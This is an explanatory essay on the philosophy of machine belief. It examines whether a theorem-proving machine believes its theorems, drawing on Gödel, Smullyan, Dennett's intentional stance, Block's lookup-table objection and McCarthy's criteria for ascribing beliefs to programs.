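# Belief, assertion and provability in machines, and the intentional stance

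## What it means to say that a machine believes its theorems

Some logicians and AI researchers say that a machine believes the theorems it derives from axioms. In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, Bruno Marchal (2004) defined a machine as believing a proposition p if and only if it asserts p. He wanted a precise way to discuss what a machine could correctly state about itself. Other writers use proof instead of assertion. Here, "the identification" refers to the general claim that a machine believes exactly what it asserts or proves.

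Belief in the everyday sense seems to involve more than proving a sentence. Someone who believes that the last bus has gone starts walking or rings a friend. She need not have said anything aloud, and she may never notice much of what follows from her beliefs. Philosophers disagree about which of these features a believer must have, and so about whether calling a machine's theorems its beliefs describes real belief or only gives a mathematical notion a psychological name. The answer affects how people read Gödel's theorems, which some authors state as results about what machines can believe. It also affects what people can conclude from the sentences a computer displays.

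### A machine that prints theorems

A machine could start from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, apply a few fixed rules, and print each result on a numbered line. Suppose line 117 reads "q", line 191 reads "Bp" and line 207 reads "p → q" (if p, then q), where the letters abbreviate longer sentences. The programmer Hal Finney made up these three lines to question the identification of a machine's beliefs with its theorems, and Marchal quotes them in a mailing-list reply of July 2004.

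A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving sentences from them. The toy machine's language has a symbol for zero, a symbol s for "the next number after", signs for plus, times and equals, and the usual logical vocabulary. The number 4 is written s(s(s(s(0)))), as in Gaifman's *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show* (2000). The main rule is modus ponens, which allows "C" to be derived from "A" and "if A then C". A theorem is any sentence that can be derived from the axioms by the rules in a finite number of steps.

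Peano arithmetic has few axioms. Zero is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. Two axioms govern addition and two govern multiplication. By induction, if zero has some property, and the successor of every number with that property also has it, then every number has it. Let q be "1 + 1 = 2", or s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)), where s(x) is the successor of x. The axioms for addition are that x + 0 = x and that x + s(y) = s(x + y). The second gives s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0), and the first gives s(0) + 0 = s(0). The sum is therefore s(s(0)), and the machine can print line 117.

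Line 207, p → q, then follows easily. Benjamin Church's notes *Provability Logic* (2022) list among the axioms of logic every sentence of the form A → (C → A). Substituting q for A and p for C gives q → (p → q), and modus ponens with line 117 yields p → q. The derivation doesn't use p as a premise, so it would work even if p were false. Here p is "there is no largest prime number", a theorem of Peano arithmetic that the machine has not printed by line 207.

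A system is consistent if it derives no contradiction, and sound if all its theorems are true. In Marchal's example, a machine that asserts that London is the capital of France is unsound, because the assertion is false, but it is still consistent. It becomes inconsistent only when it also asserts that London is not the capital of France. Another of the logical axioms that Church lists is ¬A → (A → C), where ¬ means "not", so a machine that asserts both A and ¬A can derive any C, including "0 = 1", with two uses of modus ponens. Raymond Smullyan (1987), in *Forever Undecided*, a book of logic puzzles built around Gödel's theorems, argues that Peano arithmetic is consistent because only true sentences are provable in it.

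The sentences of Peano arithmetic are about numbers, so expressing "Bp", which is about a sentence, requires coding sentences as numbers. One simple code replaces each symbol with a digit, as Smullyan does for the basic symbols of one of his imaginary machines. If 0 gets the digit 1 and the equals sign gets 6, "0 = 0" becomes 161. A derivation is a list of sentences, so it gets a number too. Checking whether one number codes a derivation of the sentence coded by another is a routine calculation, and arithmetic can express it. Gaifman describes the formula that does so, "y is a proof of x". Whenever n codes a proof of the sentence coded by m, the system can prove that it does.

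Bp abbreviates the sentence "there is a number that codes a derivation of p". Logicians call the formula B a provability predicate. The letter comes from the German word *beweisbar*, which means "provable". Smullyan also uses it for "believes", and calls the overlap a fortunate coincidence.

Kurt Gödel used a code of this kind in 1931 to prove two theorems about formal systems. Smullyan explained the first in an interview with Simply Charly, saying that any mathematical system containing at least elementary arithmetic has a sentence that is true but not provable in it. The system must also be consistent, and there must be a mechanical test for what counts as an axiom. Gödel's example is a sentence G for which the system proves "G if and only if not BG". The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states the second theorem as "no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove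 its own consistency". For the toy machine, the line "not B(0 = 1)" therefore never appears, although it is true.

Smullyan warns against reading Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as a reason to doubt the consistency of arithmetic. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would give us no reason to believe that the system is consistent.

### Three versions of the identification

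Suppose the machine has just printed line 207. What does it believe?

On the output version, the machine believes p if and only if it has printed p. It believes that 1 + 1 = 2, which it has printed, but not yet that there is no largest prime, which it can prove but has not printed. If it first prints p on line 40,312, it acquires the belief at that line. The main advantage of the output version is that anyone with the printout can check what the machine believes and when it came to believe it.

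Marchal's definition by assertion is of this type, but he adds a condition that fits poorly with it. He writes that we should choose a machine "sufficiently chatty" to assert any of its beliefs, or to assess them when someone asks. If a machine can have beliefs that it does not assert, then belief is not the same as assertion. But Marchal is probably setting a rule for the machines he wants to study rather than offering a general theory of belief.

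On the derivability version, the machine believes p if and only if p is derivable from its axioms by its rules, whether or not it has printed p. On this version it does believe that there is no largest prime, and it already believed this at line 1, because what is derivable depends on the axioms and rules, not on how long the machine has been running. So the machine never learns anything, and unplugging it removes none of its beliefs.

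Logicians accept this because they usually imagine the machine running forever. Smullyan notes that a programmer can add instructions guaranteeing that the machine will eventually print everything it can print. Given endless time and paper, such a machine prints every theorem, so the derivable sentences are the same as the sentences printed at some time or other. Smullyan readily accepts that his imaginary reasoners must then be something like immortal.

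The output and derivability versions differ enormously for real machines, because real machines stop. The logic of Peano arithmetic includes the axiom "every x is equal to x", from which "n = n" follows at once for any number n. If n is 10 to the power 100, each side of that equation in the toy machine's notation has 10 to the power 100 copies of the symbol s, while the observable universe has roughly 10 to the power 80 atoms. The sentence is a trivial theorem, but no machine will ever print it in that form. A more compact notation does not help much, because any printer can print only finitely many strings before it wears out, and there are infinitely many theorems. For a real machine, the two versions therefore differ on all but a finite number of theorems.

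The self-report version claims that the machine's formula Bp means that the machine believes p. On this version, line 191 is the machine's report that it believes there is no largest prime. If we also accept the output version, the report is false when it appears, because the machine has not printed p by line 191 and so does not believe it. (The rules don't require the machine to print p before Bp.) The report is true if we accept the derivability version instead.

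The reason is that logicians define B only by the existence of a derivation, with no reference to line numbers, paper or time. Church proves that Bp is a theorem exactly when p is, in any system that meets a condition somewhat stronger than consistency, as Peano arithmetic does. So B accurately tracks what is derivable. Whether it thereby tracks what the machine believes depends on whether the derivability version was right.

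Even the match with derivability can fail. We can add the false sentence "B(0 = 1)" to the machine's axioms. Peano arithmetic cannot refute this sentence, by Gödel's second theorem, so adding it produces no contradiction. The altered machine prints that "0 = 1" is derivable from the Peano axioms, and hence from its own axioms, which include them. But "0 = 1" is not derivable from its axioms, so the machine never prints it. If B means "I believe", the machine is consistent but has a false belief about its own beliefs.

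### Who uses it, and why

Smullyan did the most to popularize the vocabulary. In *Logicians who reason about themselves*, a 1986 conference paper, and then in *Forever Undecided*, he recast theorems about formal systems as stories about reasoners who visit an island of truth-tellers and liars. He was more careful than some who followed him. In *Forever Undecided* he attributes belief to the reasoners and provability to the systems, and presents results about one as counterparts of results about the other. When he writes that a machine "knows" the truth of its axioms, he generally puts the word in quotation marks.

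Marchal drops the quotation marks around "believe". He assumes that human beings are machines and works out what follows, partly by "interviewing" a machine about itself, which requires treating the machine as having opinions. He told one correspondent that he says "believe" because Smullyan does and because the word suits a psychological view of Gödel's result, adding that any choice of word has some defect. In a 2019 mailing-list post, he still recommended Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* as the most explicit introduction to his theory.

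AI researchers came to something similar through practical work. Many of their programs for common-sense reasoning store knowledge as sentences in a logical notation and use rules to derive new ones. Such a program might store both "Mary's phone number is 5766" and "Bill believes that Mary's phone number is 5766", since a program that deals with people has to keep track of what they think. Programmers already needed the word "believes" for Bill, so they found it natural to use it for the program too.

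These cases are attractive because they are exact. Nobody can list a person's beliefs or prove a theorem about them, but if the toy machine believes its theorems, we can prove that it will believe q whenever it believes both p and p → q. The logic for this already existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Gödel remarked in 1933 that one can treat provability as a modal operator, an expression that attaches to a sentence in the way "necessarily" does. "Believes" attaches to sentences in the same way, so one set of formulas can serve for both. Gödel's second theorem then becomes the statement that a consistent machine of this kind never believes in its own consistency. Before we can treat this as a discovery about self-doubt, we need to justify calling the machine's theorems beliefs.

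### What a believer has to do

We read the marks on line 117 as "1 + 1 = 2" because we know the notation, but it is not obvious what would make them about numbers for the machine. Marchal assumes that what the machine prints has its ordinary meaning when he treats the sentence about London as a mistake in geography. Yet someone who types the same sentence to test a printer has made no mistake, because she does not mean it. If a believer must mean what it prints, the output version is incomplete.

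The derivability version conflicts with a different expectation about belief, because people do not believe everything that follows from what they believe. A beginner who has learned the rules of chess has no opinion on whether White can force a win, although the rules settle it. One can reply that the toy machine is an idealised believer and the beginner a defective one, or that "believes" has changed its meaning. The choice matters most for theorems that no actual machine will run long enough to print.

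Line 191 bears on a long-standing philosophical debate about whether a person can be wrong when she says that she believes something. In Smullyan's comic dialogue *An Epistemological Nightmare*, an epistemologist mocks his colleagues for debating the matter and sets out to settle it with a machine that reads brains. We do not need such a device for the toy machine, because we can inspect its axioms. But inspecting them does not settle whether a line that contains the letter B is a statement about belief at all, or whether a machine that gets such lines wrong is mistaken about its own mind or only about arithmetic.

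Finally, the toy machine does nothing with its theorems except print them. If a machine in a burning building printed "the building is on fire" and continued down its list, many people would hesitate to say that it believed the building was on fire. They would hesitate much less if the machine printed nothing and opened the doors. The philosopher Daniel Dennett starts from cases like the second one. In taking his intentional stance, we attribute beliefs to a system when doing so is a good way to predict its behaviour.

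## The intentional stance as a method for attributing belief

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explained his method with the example of a chess player who wants to predict a computer opponent's next move. He distinguished three ways to do this, which he called the physical, design and intentional stances. Only the intentional stance involves attributing beliefs to the computer.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

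A player who takes the physical stance predicts the reply from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. She would have to trace the effects of her keystrokes through every circuit until the machine printed its reply. Dennett accepts that this would work in principle, but a computer has too many relevant physical variables for anyone to do it. People mostly take the physical stance towards computers when something has gone wrong, such as when they predict that a flooded machine will not start. Nobody can predict a breakdown from the other two stances unless the designers planned it.

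A player who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the machine will do what its designers built it to do. If she has the program, she can work out the move by following its instructions with pencil and paper. She can divide the machine into small parts, such as transistors and switches, or into larger ones that propose strategies and test their consequences. A typist uses the same stance when she expects the typewriter's bell to ring as the carriage nears the margin. These predictions fail when a part breaks.

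By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. The player could still work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. She would then be taking the intentional stance. "Intentional" here is a philosopher's term for states that are about something, as a belief can be about Paris, and does not mean "deliberate".

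To make the prediction, she first settles what the machine's goals are and how much each matters. In chess these include checkmate, winning pieces and defence. She then adds the constraints, which are the rules and the starting position, and the information the machine has, including any misinformation. The machine normally has information about where all the pieces stand, and might also have some about her, such as that she cannot see four moves ahead or has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. Finally, she works out the most rational move for a machine with those goals, constraints and information, and predicts that the machine will make it.

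Suppose a chess player leaves a knight where her computer opponent can take it. She might expect the computer to take it, because winning pieces is one of its goals. But if taking the knight would lose the computer a rook a few moves later, the prediction depends on whether the computer has found that line. In a similar example from *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), the computer leaves the knight alone because it knows that taking it would lose its rook, and it does not want that. If the computer takes the knight anyway, the player may conclude that it looks only two moves ahead and adjust her later predictions.

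Dennett admits that such predictions are precarious. The player may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, several moves may be equally good, or she may be too weak a player to find the best one. The program may also have flaws that lead it to play badly. But he observes that the predictions came true often enough to be useful, and that no other method was manageable for the best programs.

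In this procedure the player says that the machine "has information", and Dennett argues that this phrase commits her to no less than "believes" would. He imagines a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. In one sense the sheik possesses the information in it, but we could not use its article on Peru to predict how he would plan a journey there. The information that the player attributes to the computer has to affect its choice of move, and possessing information in that way is very like believing it. A theorem on the toy machine's printout is stored, but whether the machine possesses it in this stronger sense depends on what the machine can do with it.

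Dennett treats the choice of stance as a practical decision. Someone playing against a computer does well to take the intentional stance towards it. She can refuse, but she will probably lose. An engineer redesigning the program needs the design stance, and someone repairing the hardware needs the physical stance. One person can do all three jobs without contradicting herself.

In 1971 Dennett dismissed doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs. His definition of an intentional system requires only that we can explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. The predictions are the same whether we call the attributed states "beliefs" or "belief-analogues". This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't show that "belief" is the right word, because the argument works equally well for any word.

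### Useful fiction or real pattern

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett did claim that it was the right one. He wrote that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

Dennett tries to combine two views of belief that philosophers usually treat as rivals. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, which is a fact about the inside of the body regardless of what anyone thinks. On the other, it is like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on the interests of the person asking. Dennett holds that belief is objective, but that we can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and checking how well the predictions turn out. He is therefore an interpretationist, who thinks that to have a belief is to be well interpreted as having it. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) also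 name Donald Davidson as an interpretationist.

The view would be empty if it made everything a believer. Dennett illustrates this problem with the lectern he was speaking from. We could say it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. It should then stay where it is, and it does. Dennett answers that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so attributing them doesn't help us predict it. Attributing beliefs and desires does help us predict people, animals and chess computers, and often we have no other practical way to do so.

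This answer seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick put the objection to Dennett by imagining Martians who could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, just as an engineer does not need to attribute them to a thermostat. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a pattern in what people do. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, with other words or on another telephone, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Someone who thinks only about particles will not notice that all of these are orders for 500 shares. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter.

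Other remarks by Dennett sound less realist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of a consensus he saw emerging among interpretationists. According to that consensus, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". A reader could reasonably conclude that beliefs are useful fictions.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to explain a position between the view that beliefs are fictions and the virus view. He had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody can find by cutting an object open but which help predict how it will move. Some critics attacked the comparison because they thought centres of gravity were obviously fictional, and others because they thought them obviously real. He therefore proposed a test that uses a simpler case.

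Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For example, a picture of 900 dots might have ten rows of ninety, each alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Giving the rule for a row and the number of rows takes far fewer, so the stripes are real even if nobody has noticed them. If a few dots have the wrong colour, the description can list them as exceptions. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so a dozen exceptions add only about 120. The saving shrinks as the number of errors grows, and a completely random picture has no description shorter than the full list.

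To connect this with belief, he returns to the chess computer, this time inside John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell turns or stays off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, so anyone who applies it can predict the next state without error. Mathematicians have shown that some arrangements of cells work as a general-purpose computer, so one of them could play chess. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing arrangement containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells.

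An observer who knew only the rule could predict the computer's next chess move by calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. If she realised that the cells were playing chess, she could instead look for a good move in her head. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the machine, but she would save an enormous amount of calculation. This example answers Nozick better than the stockbroker does, because the grid's physics is complete and visible, and the description in terms of beliefs and goals is still far shorter.

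Dennett accepts the test's awkward consequence that two different descriptions can both be shorter than the data, even though some of what counts as pattern in one counts as error in the other. He imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs to a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do. Both do well for many years, but one day Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. If Brown is right, Jones can count this as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs.

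The identification replaces belief with notions that do not have this indeterminacy. The toy machine either has or has not printed a given sentence by line 207, and a sentence either follows from the axioms or does not, even when nobody knows which. So if Dennett is right, replacing belief with proof gains exactness partly by leaving out the cases in which a question about belief has no answer.

At the end of *Real Patterns*, Dennett declined to say whether his view was a kind of realism, and left the label to anyone who found it helpful. In *Intentional Systems Theory*, a later handbook chapter, Dennett (2007) presented the view primarily as an analysis of what everyday words such as "believe" and "desire" mean.

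### A belief that no stored sentence states

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there must be more to belief than a pattern in behaviour. He argued that people think in an inner language, and that to believe something is to have a sentence of that language in the head, playing the right part in thought. In "A Cure for the Common Code?", a review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, Dennett replied with a complaint he had heard from the designer of a chess program, that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early".

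The remark was useful, because an opponent who accepted it could expect to chase that queen around the board. But the program contained no sentence, in any code, that meant "I should get my queen out early". A program might play this way because it scores positions by the number of squares its pieces can reach. A queen reaches more squares than any other piece, so moving her out early would tend to raise the score. The belief about the queen would then describe how the program plays as a result of the programmer's instruction to count squares.

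In *True Believers*, Dennett says that some version of Fodor's inner-language hypothesis will probably prove correct, since nobody has thought of a detailed alternative. He insists, however, that it is a hypothesis about what produces the pattern, and that someone can doubt it without doubting that people have beliefs. Language users do sometimes come to believe that a particular sentence is true, but he regards these as special cases and a poor guide to belief in general.

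If a program can have a belief that it stores nowhere, it can presumably store or print a sentence it does not believe. Suppose the rival program printed "A queen should stay at home in the opening" before every game and then brought its queen out on the third move. An opponent who relied on the printed sentence would keep predicting the program's moves badly. On Dennett's method, she should judge its beliefs by its moves and conclude either that it believes the opposite of what it prints or that the printing has no connection with its chess.

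The printed sentence is still evidence, because printing is something the program does, and the opponent should consider it along with everything else. How much it shows depends on what other beliefs and desires she attributes to the program. Dennett makes the same point about a man standing under a tree. His standing there suggests that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. We could ask him whether he thinks the tree will shelter him, but his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell us the truth. No single act reveals a belief by itself. But Dennett thinks people's statements are generally a good guide to their beliefs, because what they say normally fits with what they do.

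Dennett also considers a theory of someone's brain that would let us predict every sentence she would agree to. The theory might have identified her beliefs, or only what he calls "assent-inducers", states that make her say yes. To decide which, we would have to check how consistent, reasonable and true the sentences were as a set. The output version of the identification omits this check.

The toy machine's theorems would do well on consistency and truth, but the intentional stance does little to help us predict what the machine will do. To find out what it will print on line 208, we check which rule comes next in its program. If we then said that it wants to print theorems and believes that this one follows from lines 117 and 207, we would be fitting the beliefs to a prediction we already had, as with the lectern. The machine does use its theorems as premises for further theorems, which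 is part of what a belief does, but nothing else in its behaviour depends on them.

### A table of replies and a remote-controlled body

Ned Block and Christopher Peacocke each described a case in which whether a system has beliefs seems to depend heavily on how it produces its behavior. If a belief is a pattern in what a system does, how the system produces that behavior should not matter.

Block argued against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it behaves intelligently. The best-known version of this idea is Alan Turing's test, which Block describes in a chapter in the readings for edX's *Minds and Machines*. A judge communicates with a computer and a person for a fixed time, say an hour, and the computer is intelligent if and only if the judge cannot tell them apart. In a 1981 paper, Block imagined a machine that would pass. Its programmers list and store every sensible conversation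 that could take place within the hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as its programmers could make them, but Block concluded that the machine, which only looks things up, has the intelligence of a toaster.

Someone who took the intentional stance towards this machine would predict its behaviour well. If the judge told it that her dog had died, she could expect it to offer condolences and to remember the dog ten minutes later. So on Dennett's account it seems to be a believer.

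Dennett replies that nobody could build such a table. If the judge makes thirty remarks in the hour and chooses each from 1,000 sensible ones, the table must cover 1,000 to the power 30, or 10 to the power 90, sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett argues in *True Believers* that the brain, which is finite, compact and fast, must have overcome this combinatorial explosion by using some economical way of representing the world. If so, a real system that we can predict from the intentional stance across a wide range of situations cannot be a table, and successful prediction is good evidence about what is inside it.

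This is convincing advice about real machines, but it is an incomplete reply to Block. He was asking what intelligence is, and a definition of intelligence can be wrong about a machine even if nobody could build it. If the table would have no beliefs even in a universe large enough to hold it, then believing must involve more than being predictable. Dennett could answer that we have no reason to trust our intuitions about such a universe. That may be true, but it would also prevent him from using those intuitions to support his own view.

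Peacocke's 1983 book *Sense and Content* describes a body that looks human and behaves exactly as a human would. In place of a brain, it has equipment that sends signals to a computer on Mars and receives instructions back. The Martians have given the computer an enormous list of what a typical person with a given history would do in response to each stimulus. Peacocke thought it clear that the body has no beliefs, although an observer on Earth could interpret it as easily as she interprets her neighbours.

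An interpretationist can reply that the observer has drawn the boundary in the wrong place. Dennett's account applies to systems, and it does not require a system to be in one piece. The body does very little when the signal is blocked, so if anything here has beliefs, it is the body and the computer together. This answers the objection about remote control. But the computer on Mars works from a list, so the larger system is Block's machine with a body, and Dennett has to fall back on saying that nobody could build it.

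Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. On the pure view, being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them. The supplemented view adds that certain background conditions must also hold. One motive for adding a condition is that some pure versions might imply that thermometers have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take Dennett to add the condition that attributing beliefs to a system must let us explain it better than we could by treating it as a physical object or an artefact.

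Dennett's condition rules out the lectern but probably not Block's machine. Nobody could predict the machine's replies by reading through its 10^90 entries, but anyone who treated it as a sensible person would predict them fairly well. To exclude it, an interpretationist would need a condition on how a system produces its behaviour, perhaps that it work out its replies from a limited stock of information. She would then have to look inside a system before saying that it believed anything. The toy machine would easily meet this second condition, since it derives everything it prints from a few axioms and rules. It would still fail Dennett's, because we can predict it just as well without mentioning beliefs.

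## McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs to a program

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", agreed with Dennett about why we should attribute beliefs to machines. He was more interested in which beliefs to attribute to which machine, and in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) he proposed seven criteria for deciding.

McCarthy wanted rules for ascribing knowledge because programmers need them. A program that plans trips, for example, has to work out what travel agents and airline reservation computers know. McCarthy calls an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine, which a legitimate ascription may not do.

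McCarthy thinks that ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even to someone who has its complete listing, because that person usually cannot observe the program's current state directly, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. He illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, as *Real Patterns* did twelve years later. He imagines robots that are made of cells and know the grid's physics and initial state. They can simulate their world, but only more slowly than it runs, so they can never catch up with the present. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would have to predict the others by assuming that they do what they believe will achieve their goals.

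### A predicate for belief

McCarthy writes B(s, p) for "when the machine is in state s, it believes the sentence p". His B is part of the language used to describe the machine, unlike the toy machine's provability predicate B, which is a formula in the toy machine's own language.

We also choose the language of p for convenience, and the machine need not store or process any sentences in that language. For example, we could state a dog's beliefs in English, or in French sentences within an English report. So McCarthy, like Dennett, allows a machine to have beliefs that it doesn't store anywhere.

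If we know how a particular machine works, we can define B for it by specifying which of its states count as believing which sentences. McCarthy calls this a first-order definition. A general definition would do this for any machine in any surroundings. He does not see how to give one and thinks it impossible, though he doesn't prove this. One thermostat might register the temperature by the bend in a metal strip and another by a number in a chip, for example, and a general definition would have to state what these have in common with each other and with a state of someone's brain. Defining beliefs by behaviour doesn't work either, because one mental state can stop another from affecting behaviour, as when someone thinks you are stupid but is too polite to say so.

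McCarthy therefore proposes a second-order definition, which is a test for candidate versions of B. Each candidate is a complete assignment of beliefs to the machine's states. It counts as good if it agrees with our ideas about what such a machine would believe, even if the beliefs themselves are false.

The test applies to whole assignments of beliefs, but McCarthy also uses it to settle questions about single beliefs. A machine believes p in a given state if every reasonably good assignment includes that belief for that state. In Dennett's example, if Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella are the only reasonably good ones, then by McCarthy's rule she believes whatever appears in both. Where the accounts differ, we cannot say that she believes either version.

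### The seven criteria

Three of the criteria concern how the beliefs fit together. The set of beliefs should contain sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its members. It should change reasonably over time, and not too fast, with new beliefs following from old ones or arriving as observations or messages. It should also be as consistent as possible. McCarthy expects that we will sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines, as we do to people, but he would like the inconsistency confined to some areas.

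Two more criteria connect the beliefs with what the machine does. First, we can treat some beliefs as goals, such as "It would be good if the room were warm", and then check whether the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. The more of its behaviour we can explain this way, the better the assignment of beliefs. Second, if we can interpret sentences the machine produces as assertions, we should count them among its beliefs, unless we are ascribing to it a goal that involves lying. Ideally, we should also be able to explain why making those assertions serves its goals.

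McCarthy adds that we will sometimes want to ascribe introspective beliefs, such as a program's belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston. Finally, he prefers economical assignments. If one assignment includes only some of the beliefs in another and still accounts for all the machine's outputs and changes of state, we should choose the smaller one, which is why we ascribe no beliefs to a stone.

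McCarthy admits that these criteria are vague. He expected further work to make them somewhat more precise, but thought they should stay rather vague because we want to ascribe belief in a family of different cases.

### Three beliefs for a thermostat

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and leaves it unchanged in between. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and the goal that the room should be OK. The philosopher John Searle, who thought this absurd, once asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed. In Searle's account, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy listed the three beliefs.

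The assignment does well on several of the criteria. The thermostat's beliefs change when the temperature changes, so they come from observation. It never has two conflicting beliefs at once, and it signals the furnace in the way that would achieve its goal. McCarthy also ascribes only three beliefs to it, and none about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on.

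Other criteria do not apply to the thermostat. It does no reasoning, so we cannot ask whether it draws obvious conclusions. It sends commands but asserts nothing, and it has no beliefs about its beliefs. McCarthy also says we need not suppose it understands the concept "too cold", because the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language, not the thermostat's.

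McCarthy concedes that nobody needs the three beliefs to understand a thermostat. Their main benefit is that they apply to thermostats in general, while the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary. They can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was wrong. The heating controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

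McCarthy then asks whether a thermostat still knows that the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He would still say that it knows, because this helps a repairer find which part has failed. He justifies this by treating the thermostat as part of a broken temperature control system rather than as a collection of parts. So a machine can keep a belief that it can no longer act on, but it seems this is only because we know how the machine would act if someone repaired it.

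### The criteria applied to the toy machine

The toy machine's theorems satisfy the consistency criterion, since Peano arithmetic is consistent. The altered machine with the false axiom "B(0 = 1)" satisfies it too, because a good assignment can include false beliefs.

The output version also fits the criterion on change over time fairly well. The machine gains one belief per line, and each follows from the axioms or from earlier lines. It may be slow to reach an obvious consequence, as when it prints q at line 117 but p → q only at line 207. But McCarthy requires only that the machine believe sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its beliefs, so this delay is probably acceptable.

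The derivability version does worse because it gives the machine the same beliefs in every state, so the s in B(s, p) makes no difference. McCarthy says that ascribing a mental quality should convey information by distinguishing a machine's present state from its other possible states or from the states of other machines. The derivability version can distinguish the toy machine from a machine with weaker axioms, but it gives no information about the toy machine's present state.

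The version with the larger set of beliefs is also less economical. If the machine prints its axioms before using them, it needs only the printed lines as premises for the next line. The output version's smaller set of beliefs then explains as much as the larger set, so it is preferable under McCarthy's rule.

Someone who accepts the output version in effect uses McCarthy's criterion about assertions as a complete definition of belief. McCarthy treats assertion as one source of evidence among several, and allows for machines that lie. The toy machine has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, so the criterion about goals can hardly be applied to it. Even if we say that its goal is to print theorems, its supposed belief that 1 + 1 = 2 does not explain why it printed line 117.

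The thermostat with cut wires had also stopped affecting anything, but we know what it would do once repaired. The toy machine was never connected to anything, so no repair would lead it to act on its theorems.

Line 191, "Bp", is a possible introspective belief. McCarthy's criterion allows us to ascribe such beliefs but does not require us to read any particular formula as one. He also distinguishes believing the laws of logic from merely using them. Many programs of his time could apply modus ponens, but in his view they didn't believe it, because they could not reason about their own ability to use new facts. To believe it, a program would need a language with sentences about sentences and some kind of reflection principle connecting what it can prove with what is true.

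The toy machine's numerical code gives it such sentences, but it cannot prove every sentence of the form "if p is provable, then p". If it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could combine this with its theorem that 0 is not 1 to derive "not B(0 = 1)", which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Although the machine uses its rules on every line, it is therefore doubtful whether McCarthy would say that it believes in them.

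### Rival assignments and cryptograms

McCarthy also considered programs designed to store information as sentences in a logical language, infer new sentences, and act on the conclusions that they expect to advance their goals. He hoped that his definition would approve of counting the built-in sentences as such a program's beliefs, and wrote that it would be somewhat embarrassing if an entirely different set of beliefs did as well or better. So for McCarthy it is not true by definition that a program believes its stored sentences, even in this case, where it seems most natural to say so.

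McCarthy expected that very different assignments of beliefs to a program would rarely work equally well, and he compared the problem to solving a cryptogram. We guess the cipher and the message together, and accept the guess if it produces a plausible text. We cannot prove that our solution is the only one, but people almost never find two unless the cryptogram is very short. His second-order definition corresponds to the general idea of a cipher, and each assignment of beliefs corresponds to a particular cipher. He added that if very different assignments often worked equally well, we would keep running into unresolvable ambiguities about what our acquaintances believe.

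The comparison suggests that simple machines should be the hard cases, because there is so little to decipher in them. McCarthy describes a second way of assigning beliefs to the thermostat, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he says it is not clear which assignment is better.

A rival assignment of beliefs also fits the toy machine. Instead of the belief that 1 + 1 = 2, we could ascribe the belief that "1 + 1 = 2" follows from the axioms, and do the same for every other line. We would then read each printed line as a report that a sentence follows, rather than as a claim about numbers. The new beliefs are consistent, are as numerous as the old ones, and change at the same moments. Given the goal of printing theorems, they explain the machine's behaviour better. No amount of printed text would help us choose between the assignments, because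 the rival reading makes sense of every line the machine could print, whereas a wrong guess about a cipher soon produces nonsense.

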